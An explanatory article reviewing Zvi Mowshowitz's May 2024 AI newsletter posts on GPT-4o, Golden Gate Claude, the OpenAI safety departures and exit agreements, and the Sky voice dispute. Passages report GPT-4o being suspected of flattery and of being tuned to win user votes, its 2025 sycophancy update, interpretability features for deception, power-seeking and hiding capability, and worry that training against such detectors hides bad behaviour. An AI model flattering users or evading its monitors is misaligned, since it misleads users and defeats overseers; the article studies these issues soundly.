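# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of May 2024: GPT-4o, the OpenAI departures and the Seoul summit

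## The newsletter and its verdict on the new models

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers artificial intelligence (AI) week by week. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked as a trader before he took up writing. He thinks AI much smarter than people could well kill everyone. He also thinks existing AI is very useful and that most people barely use it. He calls this everyday usefulness "mundane utility" and keeps it strictly separate from the question of catastrophic risk.

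Much of what Mowshowitz wrote in May 2024 concerns OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and assumes that readers remember its crisis of November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

Mowshowitz publishes on Substack and copies most posts to LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in its notes to *Pick Your Poison*, a later interview with him, says he writes five or more long posts a week and calls the newsletter "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". Some of his readers work at the companies he writes about. In May he held back a finished post on the Model Spec, OpenAI's new document on how its models should behave, partly to give people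 at OpenAI time to read it.

Mowshowitz quotes social media posts, company statements and papers at length and adds his own remarks between them, sometimes a paragraph and sometimes one rude line, so readers can check his opinions against the text he is discussing. But his evidence on a brand-new model is often a handful of Twitter posts by developers he happens to follow. He numbers his weekly posts and sorts the news under recurring headings such as "They Took Our Jobs" and "The Quest for Sane Regulation", and he gives large stories their own posts.

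Mowshowitz publishes his weekly post on Thursdays, so numbers 62 to 66 came out on 2, 9, 16, 23 and 30 May 2024, though LessWrong dates *AI #62* (2024) and *AI #63* (2024) a day later. He also published separate posts on GPT-4o in the week of its launch, on John Schulman of OpenAI on 21 May and on Anthropic's research on 27 May. In *AI #65* he called this the busiest two weeks he had known and listed the subjects he had to put off, including the AI summit in Seoul. On 30 May he promised a post on Google DeepMind's safety framework for the next day, but it appeared nearly three weeks later, in the same week as *AI #69*. At that point he had yet to publish the posts on Seoul and the Model Spec.

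Most items in the weekly posts were not headline news. In *AI #63*, Mowshowitz discussed a report on AdVon, the company behind the invented writers whose product reviews had appeared in Sports Illustrated. He cared less about the fakery than about the economics, arguing that a magazine spends decades earning trust and can fool any given reader only a few times before losing that trust. In the same item, he settled on "slop" as his word for AI-generated junk because he liked its echo of "spam", though he had leaned towards "drek".

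A week later, in *AI #64* (2024), he shared the news that AI route planning had saved Alaska Airlines 41,000 minutes of flying and half a billion gallons of fuel in 2023, and remarked that a few such wins could repay the whole cost of developing the technology. A correction in the comments reduced the fuel figure to half a million gallons, worth a couple of million dollars, which is too little to support his remark. In the same post, he discussed an idea from the founder of the dating app Bumble, who imagined AI "concierges" that date each other and then recommend three people in the city. Mowshowitz liked this as a search method but did not believe it would spare anyone the work of getting along with the person it found.

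### GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode turned speech into text, passed the text to a language model and read the reply aloud, which lost tone of voice and background sounds. GPT-4o is a single network that takes in text, sound and images and can produce all three. OpenAI says it answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. Developers using the model through its programming interface (API) paid 5 dollars per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 15 dollars per million of output, half the price of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. People without a subscription, who had previously mostly used the much weaker GPT-3.5, got limited free access.

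In his post on the launch, *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day*, Mowshowitz called free access the biggest difference. He expected it to change public opinion because most people had been judging AI by a second-rate model. He reasoned that OpenAI could not give away a model this fast unless its own costs had fallen by far more than half.

Mowshowitz welcomed GPT-4o because it was more useful than GPT-4 Turbo without being much smarter. On OpenAI's own benchmarks, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo on most tests and lower on one. "This is the kind of AI progress I can get behind," he wrote. He expects catastrophe, if it comes, from systems that can outthink people, whereas a cheaper, faster model that handles sound and images makes existing intelligence more useful. He therefore considered the chance of catastrophic harm from GPT-4o minimal. OpenAI's own tests supported this view, with no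 risk category rated above "medium", and more than 70 outside experts had probed the model. Mowshowitz accepted the result, though he wanted to see more of how the company had reached it. He approved of the plan to release text and images first and sound later, but doubted that problems would appear immediately, because people take time to work out what a new ability is good for.

His one specific worry, a smaller one, was that people might use the model at scale to read faces, body language and voices and then act on the readings, and that a system that can detect hesitation might also be better at persuading. He credited the policy writer Dean Ball with the point that the European Union's AI Act seemed on its face to forbid such uses in business and education.

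The division between usefulness and danger may be too neat. It works for a model that reasons about as well as its predecessor, but it is less useful for judging harms that come from a model's manner, and Mowshowitz couldn't stand GPT-4o's manner.

### Was the model made to please?

Mowshowitz wrote that he shuddered at the voice in the demonstrations, which giggled, complimented and enthused. In a mathematics tutoring demonstration, the model named the sides of a triangle and praised the pupil. He thought the pupil was lost, or acting lost, and that a good tutor would have noticed. He presumed the model was cheerful because people prefer it that way and because cheerfulness scores well on Arena.

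Arena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The votes determine ratings similar to Elo ratings in chess, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of contests that don't end in a tie. OpenAI had secretly tested GPT-4o there before the launch, under names such as "gpt2-chatbot", and *AI #62* had opened with guesses about what the model was. It led by roughly 100 points in those tests. The released model had a smaller lead but still came first, a better result than its benchmark scores would suggest.

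Mowshowitz weighed two explanations. William Fedus of OpenAI argued that Arena, if anything, understates progress, because when both models answer an easy question perfectly, people vote on style and the better model gains no advantage. The other was that OpenAI had tuned the model to win votes. Mowshowitz wrote that if OpenAI had trained it on yes-or-no feedback from users, the model would seem stronger than it was. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

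Several things made him take the second explanation seriously, including the voice and GPT-4o's answers to riddles that users had altered to give away the solution. In one old riddle, a surgeon says "I can't operate, this boy is my son", the boy's father is known to be dead, and the answer is that the surgeon is the mother. When users changed the text to state outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, GPT-4o still answered "mother", while other models of the time got it right. GPT-4o also tended to go on answering an earlier question after the user had asked a new one. A developer who writes as Sully ran variations of one prompt 50 times on GPT-4 Turbo, which passed every time, and 50 times on GPT-4o, which failed about 35 times.

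None of this is strong evidence. Sully had tuned his prompts on the older model, as another developer immediately pointed out to him. Mowshowitz granted that any new model will be worse at something in its first week, and he left the matter as a suspicion.

Mowshowitz's criticism looks better after the events of April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o late that month, ChatGPT began to praise plainly bad ideas, and the company started withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Mowshowitz had described nearly the same mechanism eleven months earlier. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI had trained the launch version that way, and the harm was different, since he had been thinking mainly of a model that looks cleverer than it is.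 But he had identified the weakness, though he treated it as an annoyance and didn't mention flattery in his risk assessment in the same post.

### Google's answer

Google held its yearly developer conference, I/O, the day after OpenAI's presentation. Mowshowitz found it tedious to follow. He listed about twenty announcements and summed them up as "everything except 'make the model smarter'". Project Astra was an early version of an assistant that could talk about what a phone's camera showed, responding about as quickly as GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3.50 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o, and Google promised a version that could take in two million tokens at once. Google also announced a cheaper model called Flash, a video generator, a phone feature that warns of scam calls during the call, and Gemini inside Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Search.

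Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was ahead on voice and on the speed and quality of a model anyone could try that day, while Google was ahead on breadth. Fortune (2024) made the same case for Google that week, arguing that Gmail, Maps, Android and its other products let it put AI in front of people who hadn't sought it out. But most of what either company had shown was still a demonstration, and Google had partly faked an earlier one. Mowshowitz wrote that demos were an unsafe foundation to build on. He thought OpenAI had won the round of publicity but declined to name a winner on substance. For his own work, he went back to ChatGPT as the default and kept Gemini for very long documents. *OpenAI and Her*, in Interconnects, likewise described the week's improvements as real but hard to capture in a benchmark.

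### The missing GPT-5

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, took the launch of GPT-4o as a sign that OpenAI did not have GPT-5, because otherwise it would have shown it. Fourteen months had passed since GPT-4, and he saw each further day without a successor from any company as evidence of diminishing returns.

Mowshowitz agreed that it was evidence and disputed the amount. If a next-generation model takes a year and a half or two years to build anyway, then its absence at month 14 is about as likely in a world where progress continues as in one where it has stalled, and an observation that is about equally likely either way should hardly move anyone. So he wrote down in advance when he would start to move. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, which gives these dates:

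| Months after GPT-4 | Date | What he would conclude from no "5-level" model | What OpenAI had released by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | May 2024 | very little | GPT-4o |
| 18 | September 2024 | still little, but the grace period ends | o1-preview (12 September 2024) |
| 24 | March 2025 | a large update, growing from there | the full o1 (December 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025) |
| 36 | March 2026 | a serious problem of some kind | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) |

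He added that an unreleased model may still exist, since a company needs months to fine-tune and test one. It would also be slow and expensive to run, rivals could train their own models on its answers, and it would use chips that could otherwise run GPT-4o. The business case for a cheap, pleasant model might have been stronger.

Mowshowitz never defined "5-level", so how well his timetable did depends on which models count. If o1 counts, it arrived almost to the day at the end of his grace period. Its gains came from OpenAI training it to reason at length before answering, rather than from the bigger model people were waiting for. It was not obvious at the time how much of an advance o1 was. Mowshowitz discussed it on The Cognitive Revolution at the end of 2024, in *Zvi's POV*, and the episode's description mentioned its utility "or lack thereof" for coding. By the spring of 2025 he was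 on the podcast again for *Is o3 AGI?*, about o1's successor, and his estimate of the chance of disaster was rising.

If only the model named GPT-5 counts, it came in month 29, well within the period in which Mowshowitz had said he would revise his view substantially. He revised it modestly. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, recorded after that release, he expected transformative AI somewhat later than before, even though he judged progress to be on trend. Marcus was right that GPT-5 was not close in May 2024, but the plateau he inferred from its absence didn't come. Mowshowitz had himself been too eager in *AI #63*, where he read a remark by an OpenAI executive as a clear intention to release a worthy GPT-5 within a year, when it took fifteen months.

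### John Schulman on an early AGI

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also had an answer to Marcus. At the time, he ran post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he "wouldn't draw too much" from the time since GPT-4, because preparing and training a new generation takes a while. Mowshowitz had a particular reason to go through the interview, because it showed Schulman's thinking before he knew he would take over what remained of OpenAI's work on controlling future AI. Schulman got that job after Jan Leike resigned, between the recording and Mowshowitz's post.

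Patel asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do a skilled person's work. Schulman did not expect it the following year but said it "could be two or three years". He guessed that AI would replace him in his own job in five. If AGI came much sooner than expected, he said, OpenAI might slow training and deployment, hold off from training a smarter version, isolate the system, or limit how widely it was used. Other developers would have to agree to similar limits, or the race would push everyone to cut corners. He thought agreement was feasible because so few organisations can afford the largest models. When Patel pressed him on what the paused companies would be waiting for, Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that." He hoped instead for a series of small releases, each a little more capable and a little safer than the last, with heavy testing and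 with other systems monitoring the deployed ones for signs of trouble.

In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024), Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised and impressed", mostly because Schulman admitted what he did not know. Mowshowitz thought Schulman had no good plan for a sudden AGI but was less confused about that than most people in similar positions. Mowshowitz had never heard a good plan from anyone else either.

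Mowshowitz still had serious criticisms. He thought the slowdown Schulman imagined was far too mild for the event Schulman was describing. In his view, Schulman assumed that change would be gradual and that present methods would still work, when a system smarter than its makers might break many of those assumptions at once. Mowshowitz also disliked Schulman's answer on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI has reason to seek power and resources because they help with almost any goal. Schulman found it hard to see why a model asked to code an app would first take over the world, though he allowed that "make money" could lead to something nasty. Mowshowitz replied that people will give AI exactly that sort of instruction. He also thought Schulman's practical thinking suited a world in which AI levels off as a helpful colleague, even though Schulman expected a machine to be doing his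 own job by about 2029.

One LessWrong commenter thought this much too kind, saying that Schulman's precautions all began with "maybe" and were the bare minimum. The transcript supports the point about wording. Mowshowitz said he was judging Schulman against the people OpenAI might realistically have appointed.

### Golden Gate Claude

On 21 May Anthropic, a rival developer, published "Scaling Monosemanticity", an attempt to find out what goes on inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Mowshowitz covered it in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024).

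While a language model reads, each token produces a long list of numbers inside it, its activations. Single positions in that list rarely mean anything a person could name. Anthropic's researchers worked from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across many positions, and that the model packs in more such directions than it has positions by letting them overlap slightly. They call such a direction a feature. To find the features they trained a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, on activations x taken from halfway through Claude. It first works out how strongly each feature i is present:

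fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the features alone:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and the network also learns eᵢ, aᵢ and c. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active for any given token, and these tend to be things a person can recognise. The largest run had 34 million features, 65 percent of which never fired in a test on ten million tokens.

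One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set it well above its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Turning up a feature for code errors made Claude report an error that did not exist, and turning it down made Claude ignore a real bug. Turning up a scam-email feature got Claude to write scam emails.

Anthropic let the public try Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Simon Willison asked it for pet pelican names, and it first suggested "Golden Gate". About 24 hours after the release, he noted that the model seemed to be gone. Mowshowitz was delighted by the model and imagined sliders for brevity, humour and flattery, the last of which he could set to a negative value.

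He was less enthusiastic about what the work meant for safety. The researchers had found features for deception, power-seeking and hiding one's strength, and warned readers not to make too much of them. Mowshowitz thought such features were almost inevitable, because nobody can predict human writing without some grasp of lying. He was also unsurprised that turning up such a feature made Claude deceive, or that it could serve as a detector, in a model that nobody had yet trained with these measurements in mind. His main concern was that once a developer uses the readings to decide how to train a model, training will favour whatever keeps the readings clean, which may include bad behaviour that the method doesn't detect. The method examined only one layer of the network, and the researchers acknowledged that some of what they wanted to find is spread across several. He also feared that people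 would think the problem was solved. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had already told Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, a claim Mowshowitz called a lie.

The sharpest objection came from the researcher Stephen Casper, who posted a critique on LessWrong the day the paper appeared. On 5 May, he had published forecasts for ten results. He gave three familiar kinds of demonstration an 80 to 99 percent chance each, and seven results of practical use, such as removing a harmful behaviour nobody had planted in the data, a 5 to 25 percent chance each. The paper delivered only the three demonstrations. Casper scored it by adding 1 − p for each result it delivered and subtracting p for each it lacked, where p was the probability he had forecast. The total was 0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74. He suspected "safety washing", research that mainly serves to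 make a company look careful.

Mowshowitz thought the standard unreasonable, because Casper was asking whether the technique beats existing tools, while Anthropic had asked whether it works at all on a large model. He agreed with the writer John Pressman that the technique is valuable because it lets the model's own concepts emerge, whereas older methods search for a concept the researcher has already chosen. One of the paper's authors had also assured him that the examples were not cherry-picked, and Anthropic had put thousands of randomly chosen features online. He conceded that the company's presentation encouraged more excitement than the results justified, and he expected most of the results Casper said were missing to arrive within a year.

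Overall, he thought the field had made some progress but was still far behind schedule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later expressed a similar view, writing that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track, but that AI itself was further along and moving very quickly.

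## The departures from OpenAI and its exit agreements

John Schulman replaced Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI had set the team up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, publicly regretted it within days and never returned to work. On 14 May 2024, the day after the GPT-4o launch, he announced that he was leaving and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike's full announcement was "I resigned."

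Leike explained his departure on 17 May in a series of posts, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and they had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. At OpenAI, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mowshowitz read this as a very polite way of saying that things were going badly wrong. He took Leike's "next generations" of models to include GPT-5, which would make this a problem for 2025 at the latest.

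OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. Leike and Sutskever had recruited Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, to OpenAI. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation shocked him and others.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz thought contained nothing new. He went through it with GPT-4o, checking whether OpenAI had already made each item public, and concluded that it had. Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, saw a shift in the reply towards testing the models OpenAI was building and away from theoretical work on controlling later ones.

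### The missing computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to that amount. It drew on the ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Five of his sources said the problem got worse after the fight over Altman's firing, while another said it had existed from the start.

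Nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. One source said it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense". He argued that OpenAI either could have kept the promise or had known from the start that it couldn't. It had also closed the team in less than a year without naming anyone else who would get the computing power.

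The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that share would be little more than 1 percent of its total in 2027. Mowshowitz considered the commitment modest but real, which makes the failure to deliver it harder to excuse.

Two years later, *OpenAI #16* (2026) quoted a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on or with the team told the reporters that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better chips for profitable work.

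These percentages refer to different totals. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled since July 2023, 2 percent of the new total would be 4 percent of the old one, which is far below 20 percent but close to 5 percent a year. So the figures alone don't rule out every reading favorable to OpenAI. Murati's remark is more damaging, if Leike's account is right, because it means a senior executive did not think OpenAI was even on a slow schedule.

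### Do the departures form a pattern?

Mowshowitz counted seven safety researchers who had left in six months: Sutskever, Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. He compared this with a Superalignment team of about 20, although the seven came from more than one team.

He also asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced each to name the ten people, past or present, most important to OpenAI's work on the safety of future AI. By his count, 23 of the 30 entries were people who had left, including the top five on every list. "Over 70% of the time is enemy action," he wrote. The lists overlap, so the 30 entries cover 17 people, 12 of whom had left.

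That share means little without a baseline. By then, seven of OpenAI's eleven co-founders, or 64 percent, had also left, and most of them were not safety researchers. Asking about "past or current" staff at any eight-year-old company will turn up many who have left. Some of the people on the lists, such as Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, are also well known for safety partly because of their later work at Anthropic. Gemini's list included Vicki Cheung, who had run OpenAI's infrastructure. Mowshowitz did not ask the chatbots for the company's ten most important engineers, whose departures he could have used as a comparison. Of the five people still at OpenAI, all but Altman had left by the end of 2024, but that figure also lacks a baseline.

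The count of seven is better because it covers a fixed period. If 15 percent of staff normally leave each year, a group of 25 would lose about two people in six months and a group of 50 nearly four. Seven is high for either group, but how far it exceeds normal turnover depends on who counts as a safety researcher, and Mowshowitz admitted that he had no full list.

Of those who left, only Leike and Kokotajlo had publicly blamed the company's conduct. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April for allegedly leaking information. Mowshowitz thought the breach sounded technical and harmless. Saunders answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit.

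Sutskever's warm farewell was a poor guide to what he thought. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that his 2023 memo also accused Altman of setting executives against one another, and that he later backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he called Superalignment's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term". He may have regained some confidence by May 2024, but Mowshowitz was right to give little weight to polite goodbyes.

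Altman also testified. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and denied that he had tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI. However, the company's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had been honest with his colleagues.

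Mowshowitz's own explanation for the departures was Altman. He took it from Sigal Samuel of Vox, whose sources described safety-minded staff losing faith in him bit by bit. He quoted several other explanations:

- Colin Fraser, who doubts the danger from superintelligence, thought OpenAI couldn't afford basic research into "ill-defined science fiction scenarios". Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI could raise almost any sum it wanted, and that Leike was complaining about work it would need within about two years. He thought a clash of cultures or a political fight fitted better.
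- A commenter saw the familiar story of a technical founder whom business people push aside once the product succeeds. Mowshowitz granted that the two main departures, taken alone, might be fallout from the board fight, or that Sutskever might have had an exciting project and taken Leike with him. He relied on the other departures to reject this. Leike in fact joined Anthropic before the end of May, while Sutskever founded a company of his own.
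- Someone posting as Mason argued that people who expected their employer to destroy humanity would break their contracts and say so. Mowshowitz answered that hardly anyone was claiming the danger was immediate. He worried that OpenAI would handle AGI badly at some unknown date, and in that situation there is never an obvious day on which to ruin oneself by speaking out.
- A researcher who posts as Gallabytes thought Superalignment had the wrong approach and was glad to see its resources go elsewhere. Mowshowitz agreed about the approach in the long run. But he expected one of the team's ideas, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, to be very useful for GPT-5. He also saw no sign that the resources were going to other long-term safety work.

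Mowshowitz's case against Altman is strongest where it rests on what Leike and the team's members described, and weakest where it rests on counting.

### The exit agreement

Few former employees had said anything critical in public. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, gave a reason. OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it, and it used their own earnings to get the promise. The arrangement worked in steps:

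1. OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity that for many was worth more than their salary. Under the joining papers, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or OpenAI would cancel even their vested units. A general release usually just means giving up legal claims against an employer, and nobody Piper spoke to had thought much about the line.
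2. When people left, they received the release itself. In the version OpenAI (2024) used that year, the only thing it offered in return for a signature was that the employee would keep the vested units.
3. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. It covered derogatory statements made to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Signers also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser and close family. If they broke these terms, OpenAI could take the equity back and claim damages.
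4. The offer expired after seven days, although the joining papers allowed 60. When two people asked for more time to get advice, OpenAI pushed back, and told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity".
5. Staff could sell their units only in tender offers, and OpenAI decided who could take part. So even someone who had signed everything could end up with units they were unable to sell.

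The release let people give information to government agencies, an exception missing from Piper's summary of it as a lifelong ban on criticism. The release was still very unusual, and TikTok was the only other major company where she found similar behaviour.

OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Mowshowitz accepted this but thought it missed the point, because OpenAI would never have had to cancel any equity if the threat of cancellation got everyone to sign. He wrote that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo, who left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Kokotajlo refused, even though he believed he would lose equity worth 85 percent of his family's net worth. He got to keep it after the story broke.

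"Everyone" was a slight exaggeration. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that tried to list all the people the agreements might bind, also named a few former employees who had declined to sign or never received the document.

### What Altman knew

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI's exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling equity, that he "did not know this was happening", and that he should have known. He added that the company was already correcting the papers and that worried former staff could contact him.

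Four days later, Vox published Piper's second article, with the documents. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and Diane Yoon, its head of personnel, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release itself. The rule that cancels vested units after 60 days is also in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding document of the company that holds the staff's equity. All three signatures on its last page are Altman's.

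Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman had known, but they don't quite prove it. The 2023 agreement calls for a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" but doesn't mention non-disparagement, and chief executives sign many long documents that they haven't read. Altman's signature does show that he had approved the power to cancel vested equity, which he said he hadn't known about.

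The case against the leadership as a whole is much stronger. Kwon admitted that the provision dated from 2019. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, yet Piper had exit papers from 29 April that still contained the old wording. Mowshowitz granted that no chief executive can read everything and that lawyers like one-sided contracts. He still didn't believe Altman, reasoning that lawyers don't add terms this extreme unless somebody asks for them.

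One reader pointed out that two months earlier Mowshowitz had written that he liked Altman and that Altman "strives for what he believes is good", and asked what had gone wrong with Mowshowitz's judgement. Another reader replied that in the very next passage Mowshowitz had written that, by all reports, nobody could trust what Altman told them. The first reader answered that Mowshowitz's posts before that one had been even warmer. Mowshowitz had warned people about Altman's honesty but had also vouched for his motives. The exit agreements gave Mowshowitz reason to reconsider his view of those motives.

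### The retraction

OpenAI gave way on 22 May, when it removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and said it would release former staff from existing ones, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. It also repeated that it would not cancel vested units.

In a second long post, on 28 May, Mowshowitz called these steps necessary and insufficient. OpenAI had told some people only that it did "not intend" to enforce the terms, an intention it could later change. He doubted that the letters were legally binding, and the release itself required both sides to sign any change. OpenAI still controlled the tender offers and kept a right to buy back former employees' units at "fair market value", which, he noted, it officially put at zero. It also had not admitted what it had done.

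Some people doubted that OpenAI had released everyone from the non-disparagement clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly confirmed their release. Piper replied in the comments that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly all of them. She had heard from many former employees, none of whom said OpenAI had left them out, and she thought most people prefer not to make public statements. Another commenter had kept quiet because, even after his release, he thought he was still bound not to mention that the clause had existed, and he had to ask OpenAI for permission.

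The clause may have silenced people less than Mowshowitz suggested. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI to found the AI testing organisation METR, wrote in the same thread that fear of losing money had never influenced her. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to stop criticism, along with AI companies' informal power to make life difficult for people and their colleagues. When a group of current and former staff spoke out in June, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their specific allegations thin. But some people did use their new freedom. In April 2025, as Fortune reported, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission.

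The tender offers turned out better than Mowshowitz expected. In late June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees sell on the same terms. In earlier sales, it had set lower limits for some former staff. OpenAI still ran the sales and wrote the rules, but it had given up much of the leverage that worried him most.

A lawyer who drafts employment agreements had contacted Mowshowitz to defend OpenAI before reading Piper's article. He thought it was normal to require a non-disparagement clause in exchange for equity, and said he'd be surprised if Anthropic didn't do the same. He also thought people who sign a general release without legal advice have themselves to blame. But he would not defend the seven-day deadline, since 21 days is more usual.

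He was partly right about Anthropic. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Severance pay is extra money that an employee can turn down, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. But former Anthropic staff had also promised not to disparage their employer, and some of the agreements left it unclear whether they could disclose that promise.

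### Should anyone work there?

In the 28 May post, Mowshowitz advised people not to take a job at OpenAI, even to work on safety. He expected the company to use their research to make its models more capable and their presence to improve its reputation. He also expected working there to change them. A new employee would make small compromises to keep some influence, and would never stop making them. Kokotajlo had done some good from inside, but only because he was willing to lose nearly everything, and Mowshowitz told readers not to assume that they would be as brave.

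He thought the advice applied even to people who consider the safety worries overblown, because OpenAI could use employees' equity against them, and anyone who can get a job there can get plenty of others. He asked people already at OpenAI to find out how bad things were and consider whether to stay.

The advice is in tension with his main complaint. He was alarmed that so few people who cared about long-term safety remained at OpenAI, and if his readers followed the advice, even fewer would. He dismissed the argument that someone worse will do the job otherwise as a poor principle in general. Rejecting that argument is reasonable for a person deciding how to live, but it doesn't settle who would do the safety work on the next model, which was the question Leike's departure had raised.

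## The Sky voice, Helen Toner and OpenAI's honesty

Two days after Altman apologised for the exit agreements, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused him of trying to copy her voice. Johansson plays an AI companion in *Her*, a 2013 film that Altman has called his favourite. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's speech using Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, many people thought they heard her.

Mowshowitz reprinted Johansson's statement in *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*. She said Altman asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT because people would find her voice comforting. She declined for personal reasons. Two days before OpenAI's demonstration on 13 May 2024, he asked her through her agent to reconsider, but OpenAI presented the product before they could talk. Altman posted a single word, "her". Johansson's lawyers then sent OpenAI two letters asking exactly how it had made Sky,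 and the company withdrew the voice. OpenAI said Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whose name it was keeping private.

### Did OpenAI lie about Sky?

Mowshowitz listed ten facts that he thought nobody disputed, "even if we take OpenAI's word for absolutely everything". Most are accurate, including the two requests, the refusal, the resemblance and Altman's post. But he wrote that OpenAI created Sky after Johansson refused and launched it two days after the second request. His own post includes evidence against that order from the journalist Nitasha Tiku, who heard Sky in September 2023 and asked an OpenAI executive whether the likeness was intentional, which he denied. Mowshowitz also wrote that Johansson had turned Altman down twice, although by her account she never answered the second request.

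He inferred from this list that OpenAI was "lying its ass off" when it called the resemblance a coincidence. He reproduced four questions that the company's statements had left open: whether OpenAI cast the actress because she sounded like Johansson, whether the actress tried to imitate Johansson, whether OpenAI adjusted the recordings to sound more like Johansson, and whether it trained the system on Johansson's own voice. He assumed that the answer to the last question was no.

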